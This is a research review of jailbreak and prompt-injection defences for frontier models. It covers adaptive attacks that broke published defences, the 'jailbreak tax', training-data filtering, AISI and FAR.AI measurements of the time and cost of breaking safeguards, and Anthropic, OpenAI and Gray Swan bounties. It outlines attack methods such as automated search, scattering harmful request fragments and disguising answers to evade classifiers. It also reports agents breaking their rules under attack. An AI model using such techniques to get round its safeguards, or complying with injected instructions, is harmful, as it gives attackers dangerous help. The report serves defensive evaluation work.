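In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations retested twelve defences that other teams had published or sold (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In the retest, the researchers broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

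Some of the twelve defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, and others put a separate filter around the model. The remaining two rely on a hidden check, such as giving the model a secret task and seeing whether untrusted text distracts it. The researchers tested ten of the defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks.

The attacks all repeated a cycle in which the attacker proposes some text, scores how well it works and improves the best versions. In the search attack, one language model wrote new versions and another scored them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 tries. In a second method, the attacking model read how the defence worked, then learned from its own successes and failures. The researchers also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

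The learning attacker broke both jailbreak defences, succeeding 98% of the time against an optimised safety prompt and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a method that trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. Many of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of office and travel tasks for an AI assistant. The table covers eight set-ups with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares the search attack that Nasr and colleagues ran with a standard attack from AgentDojo, and shows how many ordinary tasks the assistant completed with each defence in place.

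| Defence | Standard attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
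| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both stopped the standard attack every time, so that test alone showed no difference between them. PIGuard resisted the search best, but the assistant completed barely half as many tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if someone adjusted it to block fewer harmless messages. When the search succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed only 13 to 46 tries, depending on the defence.

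The results also depended on the model. Without any added defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the standard attack completely, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. With Spotlighting, the search's success rate fell to 47%, the lowest in the tests. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise it.

Human attackers found weaknesses that the search missed. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A crowd's advantage seems to come largely from its variety, which a developer's own team can't easily reproduce.

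Most human attempts failed. Against MELON, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions worked, depending on the model. The defences were broken only in that someone eventually got through, and the competition let people keep trying. Suspending accounts after repeated blocks would make it much harder to keep trying jailbreaks. It would help less against prompt injection, because an attacker may be able to practise on a separate copy of the product and send the victim only the attack that works.

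Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, for some filters, access to the filter's confidence in each decision. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and did not try to measure what this would cost an ordinary criminal or test the whole set of safeguards around a model like Sol. They report that combining several filters failed to stop their attacks, which weakens the case for using similar layers. They still recommend filters as a cheap way to block unsophisticated attackers.

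They left out CaMeL and similar systems, which fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because most of the attacks in their scenarios could not have succeeded against these systems. This supports the idea that restrictions built into a system's design can stop prompt injections that learned habits fail to stop.

### How much ability survives a jailbreak

Some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. An attacker may write a request in a cipher or hide it in a long role-play, so the model has to process the disguise as well as the question. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance a "jailbreak tax". If the tax were high enough, a developer could argue that jailbroken models do little harm, which would satisfy the most permissive meaning of "fully secure".

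In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic measured the "jailbreak tax", the capability a model loses when it is jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

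Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, lost 7.7% when using maximum thinking. These losses are relative, so a model that drops from answering 60% of questions correctly to 40% has lost a third. In percentage points, Haiku lost 20.4 and Opus 7.1. Much of the difference came from the 19 jailbreaks that used ciphers, since the stronger models could read codes that the weaker ones could not.

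This trend is bad for defenders, because jailbreaks least impair the models whose help would be most dangerous. The tax has not disappeared, though. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced performance by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. In an early trial on a longer task with several steps, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A serious attack would probably resemble that task more than a quiz, so the quiz results may exaggerate what an attacker could achieve. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

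The study covers one company's models and assumes that performance on harmless multiple-choice questions carries over to harmful requests. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so the averages include many attacks that the full system would have blocked. However, Zhu and colleagues report that an automated attack has beaten the strongest deployed classifiers, a type of safeguard that Anthropic had earlier opened to public trial, and that the attack reduces the model's ability very little.

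### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

All the defences above try to control a model that already has dangerous knowledge. A developer can instead remove the relevant documents from the training data, so that the model never learns the information an attacker wants.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. They focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, so outside filters and account bans can't dependably protect them. They used software to search the training data for terms linked to biological threats. The strictest version discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless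 ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

When the filtered models rated each possible answer separately, they did about as well as random guessing on one test of knowledge related to biological threats. They did somewhat better when they saw all the options together, possibly because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

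They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in 10,000 steps. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, had failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training for all 10,000 steps. They also still lacked the knowledge after further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which was enough to undo Circuit Breakers.

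Ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two powerful processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cheaply continue for longer. They think suitable text would be harder to get. The collection they used has 24,453 documents, and its creators spent more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. Truly dangerous material would probably require scarcer expertise, and it is unknown how much of this material an attacker would need.

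Filtering gives much weaker protection when a model can look things up. The researchers had a Claude model write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, then gave the tested models each question with the relevant summary. The filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered ones. Adding Circuit Breakers made it harder for the models to use the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

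O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, since a person who can search for a paper can also read it. This is reasonable when one short passage contains the answer, but less convincing for a highly capable model that could find dozens of papers, reconcile them and explain them to someone who could not follow them alone. The experiments did not test this, or whether a much stronger model could work out missing facts from the general biology it retains.

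The same weakness could be useful in a model that a company hosts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could leave sensitive knowledge out of the model, keep it in a separate database, and give the model access only when it is serving trusted users. Anyone else who jailbroke the model would then gain less, as long as the model could not find the same material on the open web.

Filtering also seems to suit some dangers better than others. Earlier attempts to improve models' behaviour by removing toxic text had mixed results, and some of those models became easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Parts of biology fit this description, but cybersecurity fits it poorly because finding and exploiting software flaws depends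 heavily on general programming skill, which a developer cannot remove from a model that people use to write and repair software.

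## How long experts take to break commercial models

Most laboratory studies test one defence at a time, often on small models. A commercial model has several layers of safeguards, and its developer can fix reported flaws. The most direct evidence about such a system comes from red-teaming, in which people try to break its safeguards with the developer's consent. AISI, the British government institute that jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, also records how long its experts take to break a safeguard, which is a rough measure of the safeguard's strength.

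### How AISI runs its tests

AISI has studied the capabilities and safeguards of more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. In the safeguard tests, its experts pose as attackers and try to get answers that violate the developer's policy. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) describes how the team routinely searches for new attacks, reports them to the developer and helps fix them. The team has worked this way with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers.

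Testers can have much better access than customers, as they did in the GPT-5.6 tests. OpenAI gives trusted testers this access so that they can find weaknesses before anyone else does. The hours they report therefore don't show how long an outsider would need.

AISI looks mainly for universal jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) requires such a jailbreak to work across a range of malicious requests and to produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The accuracy requirement rules out techniques that make a model comply but spoil its answers. Davies adds that his team wants techniques that would help a user through a long harmful process, and has little interest in making a model say one toxic thing.

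By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. This is good evidence that none of those systems had perfect safeguards, as the leading developers admit. A skilled team that keeps searching will usually find a jailbreak, so the time AISI needed is more useful for comparing the systems than the fact that it succeeded.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

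AISI compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert tried to get help with biological misuse from each. Breaking the older system took the expert 10 minutes, because an already public attack worked on it. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required inventing a new attack. AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference in effort and expects that a novice would need far longer. It attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, including better refusal training and real-time monitoring, and to companies' work on finding and repairing universal jailbreaks.

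The improvement is real, since someone with no special skill would probably start with published attacks, and the newer system resisted them. The figure of 40 is less reliable because it compares the time needed to look up an attack on the older system with the time needed to invent one for the newer system. Nobody had to find out how long it would have taken to invent a new attack on the older system.

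Luck also affects search times. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in every minute of searching, the times needed to break two equally strong safeguards would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in twenty. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but one search of each system is not enough to measure its size accurately.

Progress was also uneven. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. AISI has seen even less progress on open-weight models, whose safeguards a user can remove.

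Developers have concentrated on biology, and some of their classifiers cover only biology. AISI also suggests that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because a developer can block more of it without obstructing legitimate work. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, so by this reasoning it should be among the hardest subjects to protect.

This unevenness partly explains why jailbreaks appear so soon after a release. Davies points out that a developer can report strong safeguards in a system card shortly before people post toxic answers from the same model. The report and the posts may both be accurate, because the developer tested the narrow set of requests it had worked hardest to block, while the public tried other requests.

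### Do more capable models resist better?

More capable models resisted attacks slightly better than less capable ones in a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. AISI plotted each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against how well the model resisted the competitors' attacks. The correlation was about 0.31 (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in resistance. When Davies began this work, some people expected smarter models to understand their situation well enough to refuse harmful requests reliably.

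These data come from members of the public attacking many models, so they are separate from the expert times. Davies also calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability. The result is still evidence against the idea that safeguards will improve automatically as models do. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. Greater capability can also help the attacker, for example when a model understands a language or a code that the weaker system monitoring it does not.

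OpenAI's more recent results fit this conclusion fairly well. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often several models refused a fixed set of jailbreaks when tested without the outside classifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but refused only slightly more of the cyber attacks (59.0% against 57.0%) and fewer of the high-risk biology attacks (5.8% against 11.5%). OpenAI then introduced new training against jailbreaks, and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the same biology attacks. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model of the new generation, refused 73.8%.

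OpenAI built these attacks to beat earlier models, so the older models' scores look worse than they should. Half of the attacks came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had memorised the test. OpenAI acknowledges that some of Luna's improvement may come from refusing too much in general. Still, the large jump came right after a change in training and also appeared in a small model, which suggests that the training mattered more than general ability.

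### GPT-5.5: six hours and an unconfirmed repair

AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not confirm that the final version stopped the attack, because the version OpenAI provided for checking was misconfigured. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the same findings.

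OpenAI also hired outside experts to attack the model. In biology, they got past the model's own refusals after sustained effort, but the safety reasoner, a separate layer of defence, caught the serious cases. OpenAI reports that the safeguards it launched blocked all the serious biology and cybersecurity jailbreaks that these experts had found and OpenAI had verified. This shows that OpenAI had fixed the known holes, but not how long the same experts would have needed to find new ones in the repaired system.

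### GPT-5.6: a machine search and repeated rounds

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 much more heavily. Its automated searches for universal jailbreaks used computing equivalent to over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a powerful chip for running AI models. The searches included programs that gradually improved an attack and others that learned by trial and error.

OpenAI then applied the best jailbreak from these searches to CyberGym, a large set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for Sol without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI used what it had learned to strengthen the system, and the attack's success rate fell to 0%.

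That zero applies to a single attack that OpenAI already knew about. In the laboratory, models that had learned to resist known attacks often failed as soon as the attacker searched again, so evidence from people who kept looking for new attacks is more useful.

Four private organisations did this for more than a month before the launch in July, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system, and AISI attacked again. AISI succeeded every time, and some of its universal jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, with no apparent loss of ability.

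Even after OpenAI's repairs, AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. That was reasonable, because if the system had contained only a few vulnerabilities, repeated repairs should eventually have left testers with nothing to find. However, OpenAI did not publish how long each round took, so we cannot tell whether jailbreaks were getting harder for AISI to find.

### GPT-6 Astra and later models

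The results for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, look better. Four private organisations again attacked the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a technique had to unlock behaviour that the policy forbids while preserving the model's ability to do the task. For cybersecurity, OpenAI checked this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

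Astra's outside testers may have had less information than GPT-5.6's, which complicates comparing the results. OpenAI told Astra's testers which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. For GPT-5.6, it had also shown testers the safety reasoner's chain of thought, but it does not mention doing so in its description of the outside tests of Astra. If Astra's testers did not see it, they would be expected to find fewer jailbreaks. OpenAI's own team, which could read Astra's reasoning and the internal policies, found new jailbreaks that drew out help with writing exploits. OpenAI says it has put fixes in place and is still testing them.

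Models sometimes answer requests they should refuse even without a jailbreak. SecureBio, a group that works on biological threats, sent Astra ordinary requests with Astra's safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it still answered about one in six. SecureBio had noted in its test of Sol that such answers vary in how dangerous they are. Astra also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

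OpenAI's account of the jailbreak tests on Astra includes no round by AISI, which tested the model for other purposes with its safeguards off. AISI disabled the cyber classifiers for its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) to see what the model would attempt without them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) covers a later test in which Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing that test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. These tests show how much the safeguards have to block, but not how long an expert would take to break them.

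In December 2026, Gray Swan launched an independent tracker that covers some of the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This agrees with AISI's experience that persistence helps attackers, but it doesn't measure how many hours an expert needs to break a model.

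### The price of a jailbreak

Unlike AISI's trend report, FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard names the companies it compares. FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions against all four models, so its prices are easy to compare.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cybersecurity alone, $58 for every field tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
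| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The gap between Grok and the two strongest models is more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weaker models, using some components from public forums and code collections that anyone could find in about 15 minutes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the gap comes from differences in investment, because other developers already defend against every type of weakness it found. This matches AISI's view of what makes safeguards strong. FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard listing attacks that any advanced model should withstand.

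FAR.AI found working jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, so it could estimate the cost of finding them. For Fable 5 and Sol it could only estimate a minimum, and the true price of finding a jailbreak with the toolkit might be $15,000 or many millions of dollars. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and warns that a good result does not certify a model as secure.

A mechanical search through known techniques may not be the cheapest way to break a well-defended model, and a determined attacker would use whichever way was cheapest. If an expert charged $200 an hour, the six hours that AISI spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol also often took only hours, though an outside expert without AISI's access would presumably need longer.

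### What cost to break measures

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and the dollar figures have many of the same problems. Both depend on the safeguard, the attacker and what attackers know at the time. OpenAI says its outside testers have worked on several of its models and refined their methods with each one, so their hours leave out most of the learning that makes the attack possible. Privileged access also lowers the figures. OpenAI says this access makes jailbreaks easier to find but does not estimate by how much.

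Sharing a jailbreak can cut the search time per user to almost nothing. If one person spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and a thousand others use it, the search averages about 25 seconds per user. AISI's 10-minute result is an example, since someone else had already done the difficult work. Being hard to break therefore protects a model only until someone publishes a working attack. After that, protection depends on how quickly the developer fixes the vulnerability.

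Automation has a similar effect. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's toolkit lets people with little skill run attacks that once required some knowledge. Better tools also make computing hours hard to compare. OpenAI counted about 200,000 hours for one part of its automated attacks on Astra, far fewer than for GPT-5.6, but the count excludes the computing that the attacking programs used. OpenAI also says newer attackers achieve more with the same resources.

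Attackers have improved along with the safeguards. Davies says that every time developers made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it". Safeguards may still have improved between the seven-hour result of 2025 and the six-hour result for GPT-5.5 in 2026, because the tests covered different subjects and a better-equipped team may have been attacking a stronger system. To measure progress fairly, the same people would need to attack old and new safeguards with the same tools. FAR.AI could eventually provide such a comparison if it keeps testing new models in the same way.

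The effort needed to find a jailbreak also does not indicate how much harm it could do, and one that took weeks to find could still be very dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft rating system in November 2026 that scores effort and harm separately, as Anthropic's scale does. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system again gives capability gain more weight than ease of discovery.

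It is still worth making safeguards hard to break. AISI expects any given level of capability to become cheaper to build over time, so that someone will eventually offer it without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay that point, and defenders can use the delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to repair software and prepare in other ways.

How much a safeguard delays an attack depends on the attacker. Seven hours of expert work would put off most casual users, but a criminal group that employs an expert could finish it in less than a day. The disasters OpenAI plans for include a break-in at international banks that causes billions of dollars in losses, and $14,000 would be a trivial expense for anyone capable of that. However, a real attacker would risk losing accounts while searching for a jailbreak. AISI's experts presumably don't face that risk, because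 they work with the developer's permission.

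## Bug bounties and public challenges

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes, often through firms such as HackerOne, and AI developers now use them to find jailbreaks. Unlike hired experts, who are paid for their time, bounty participants are paid only for results, so a developer can put hundreds of people to work at once, including people with skills its own team lacks. To judge who has earned the reward, the developer must decide beforehand which system participants will attack, which harmful questions they must get it to answer and what counts as an answer.

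Anthropic has tried a bounty for invited testers and a challenge open to anyone, on successive versions of the same safeguard.

### The invited bounty

The safeguard is a pair of classifiers, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow, such as school chemistry, and to block, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many sample requests and answers of each kind. Software translates, paraphrases and rewrites the samples in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the model's answer as it is produced and can stop the answer partway through. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new samples.

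To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, ranging from professors and professional testers to newcomers. About 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic told them how the system worked and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top prize was for anyone who could get all ten answered with a single technique. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give.

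None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six when answers needed only half the detail the unguarded model gave, but when Sharma and colleagues required full detail, none succeeded on more than five. Many of the best reports scored well by exploiting the grading. Participants had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drawn out very long answers that gained points through volume. The half-detail scores therefore probably exaggerate how much dangerous help people obtained.

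One report did seem to succeed completely, but it had benefited from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, since the classifier had worked correctly. Excluding it was fair in a study of classifiers, but the error would still have helped a real attacker.

The prototype was also far too strict to sell. It refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

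### The public demonstration

Anthropic then made the classifiers more practical by greatly expanding the list of harmless content, resetting the thresholds for blocking and building the classifiers from a smaller model. In automated tests, the new version stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone stopped 14%. The new version raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

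In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind for a week. The table compares the two trials, using figures from Sharma and colleagues and from Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which the company updated with the results.

| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
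| Estimated hours of attack | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automatic grading during the attack |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's demonstration, so a five-day test would have missed the four participants who did so on the last two days. One, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak. Another used a technique that Anthropic considered borderline, because it needed sizeable changes for some questions and the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge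 Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

AISI summarises this trial as more than 3,700 hours of effort with one fully successful human-led attack. Anthropic's account supports this, though its 3,700 figure is approximate and three other participants also got detailed answers to every question. Anthropic counts 339 "jailbreakers" and also says 339 users passed the first question, so the participant count apparently leaves out everyone who failed that question.

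The larger crowd broke its target while spending fewer hours per person, about 11 compared with 26 in the invited bounty. Its task was easier in several ways, so this doesn't show that a large crowd with little time beats a small one with more. The classifiers blocked much less, the questions covered one subject, and participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic points out that someone trying to make a weapon could check an answer only by following it. Anthropic also left the classifiers alone all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses those users found. The trials do show how much the strictness of a safeguard matters, since the version that nobody broke refused nearly half of all requests.

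### The system of January 2026

Anthropic kept testing the classifiers through invited bounties and raised the top reward, first to $25,000 and later to $35,000. Participants found two weaknesses in the design. They could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text so that the first classifier did not recognise it. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that the second classifier, which was not given the request, did not detect the harmful content. Two attacks that combined these methods lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The large difference between the two results suggests that a better attack might reduce the model's performance less.

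*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successive redesigns. The first reads the answer together with the request. The second adds a first check by a classifier that uses less compute and sends about a tenth of all exchanges on for further checking. The third uses a probe of the model's activations for that first check, as the system around Fable 5.1 does. Layered safeguards need layers that make different mistakes, and the probe and the outside classifier tend to do so.

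In each bounty, participants tried to get a guarded model to answer eight harmful questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if its answers to more than five of the questions were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and universal if its answers to all eight were.

| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
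|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in cost is impressive, and the final version refuses only about one request in 2,000. The evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. People attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find. But it also received the fewest attempts, 198,000. If people had found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in the old design, four in 695,000 attempts, they would still have had about a one-in-three chance of finding none. For the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the questions, showed participants sample questions with the marking scheme, and moved money from partial successes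 to universal ones. These changes should have helped people find universal jailbreaks, so the fact that they found none in either version is somewhat more convincing.

According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the third version, though bounty participants had found none in more than half a million attempts. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. The final version may have similar vulnerabilities, given the automated attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers that Zhu and colleagues mention.

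### Attacks on agents, and how well they travel

Gray Swan ran a much larger public competition with AISI in March and April 2025. The targets were agents, models that can act through tools such as email, databases and online shops. Gray Swan simulated the tools and hid the models' names. In one scenario, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14, and the attacker had to get it to buy a gun. Automated judges scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts at AISI.

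*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the results for 22 models in 44 scenarios. Nearly 2,000 people shared $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts to get an agent to break its rules. More than 62,000 of these, or roughly one in 29, succeeded, including repeated successes against every model.

Prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly through the chat. The 5.7% figure is more relevant to jailbreaks, but many of the rules covered things like keeping a patient's records private. The developers had presumably put less work into enforcing these rules than into blocking help with weapons, so a successful attack on one is weak evidence about how hard it would be to get that help.

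The competition provides better evidence of how attacks transfer between models. Gray Swan and AISI tested attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses. Some attacks also needed little change to work for a different task. One template, which a user could fill with almost any harmful task, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

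Gray Swan and AISI then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, each model broke the rules in between 20% and 60% of the scenarios. With ten, the figure approached 100% for most models. Two of the 19, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so nobody had designed these attacks for them.

Jailbreaks appear so soon after a release partly because attackers can begin with whatever worked on the last model or on a competitor's. A developer can train against the attacks it knows about, but participants in private bounties and people with criminal plans may know others. Attackers also improve with practice. OpenAI's o3 joined the competition late, and Gray Swan and AISI warn that this may have inflated the success rate against it, presumably because the attackers had already had weeks to improve.

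Gray Swan has continued to run regular prompt injection competitions, with six between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week prompt injection bounty that the company is sponsoring with other developers. The bounty targets complete commercial agents, including the software around the model, so its results should be more realistic than those from simulated tools.

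### Private bounties

Most of the recent jailbreak bounties are private. Anthropic has had a standing programme for biology jailbreaks since at least March 2026, and its ordinary security bounty does not cover jailbreaks. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Accepted applicants get a set of harmful questions and free access to the latest model with its classifiers. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not describe a jailbreak publicly without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

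OpenAI has run a series of similar bounties. The first covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) followed. In both, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI opened both bounties after releasing the models, so the results could help it fix the models but not decide whether to release them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions and no fixed prize for using several prompts.

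In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the main reward to $50,000. Its announcement did not say whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. OpenAI could have raised the reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find, because too few skilled people had applied, or because it now valued the reports more, but outsiders cannot tell which. OpenAI has good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, since publishing them would help people misuse the model. But it could publish the number of participants, their hours and the number of successes without revealing any techniques, as Anthropic has done for several of its trials.

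Anthropic also ran a bounty before it launched Fable 5, and when it restored access to the model in July 2026, it opened a further HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks. It did not name a reward when it announced the programme. Security researchers can submit any cyber jailbreaks they find, whereas the biology bounties set a fixed list of questions. Anthropic plans to use its draft severity scale to decide how urgently to respond.

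A jailbreak report can count even if the technique isn't universal. Anthropic gives a technique no points for breadth if it works on only one software flaw, but Anthropic may raise the final rating if that flaw is serious and the software is widely used. Some reports remain out of scope, such as tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, which Anthropic publishes anyway. A technique also gets no points for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it doesn't account for the chance that someone else will find the same technique.

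### What participants have reason to report

The average participant earns little. Anthropic paid about $20 per estimated hour of work in the first invited bounty and about $15 in the public demonstration. However, those who found universal jailbreaks of the old classifier design took an average of 27 hours, so a $25,000 prize would have come to more than $900 an hour. People who expect to win have a good reason to take part, but a skilled tester who is unsure of winning could earn more from ordinary paid work.

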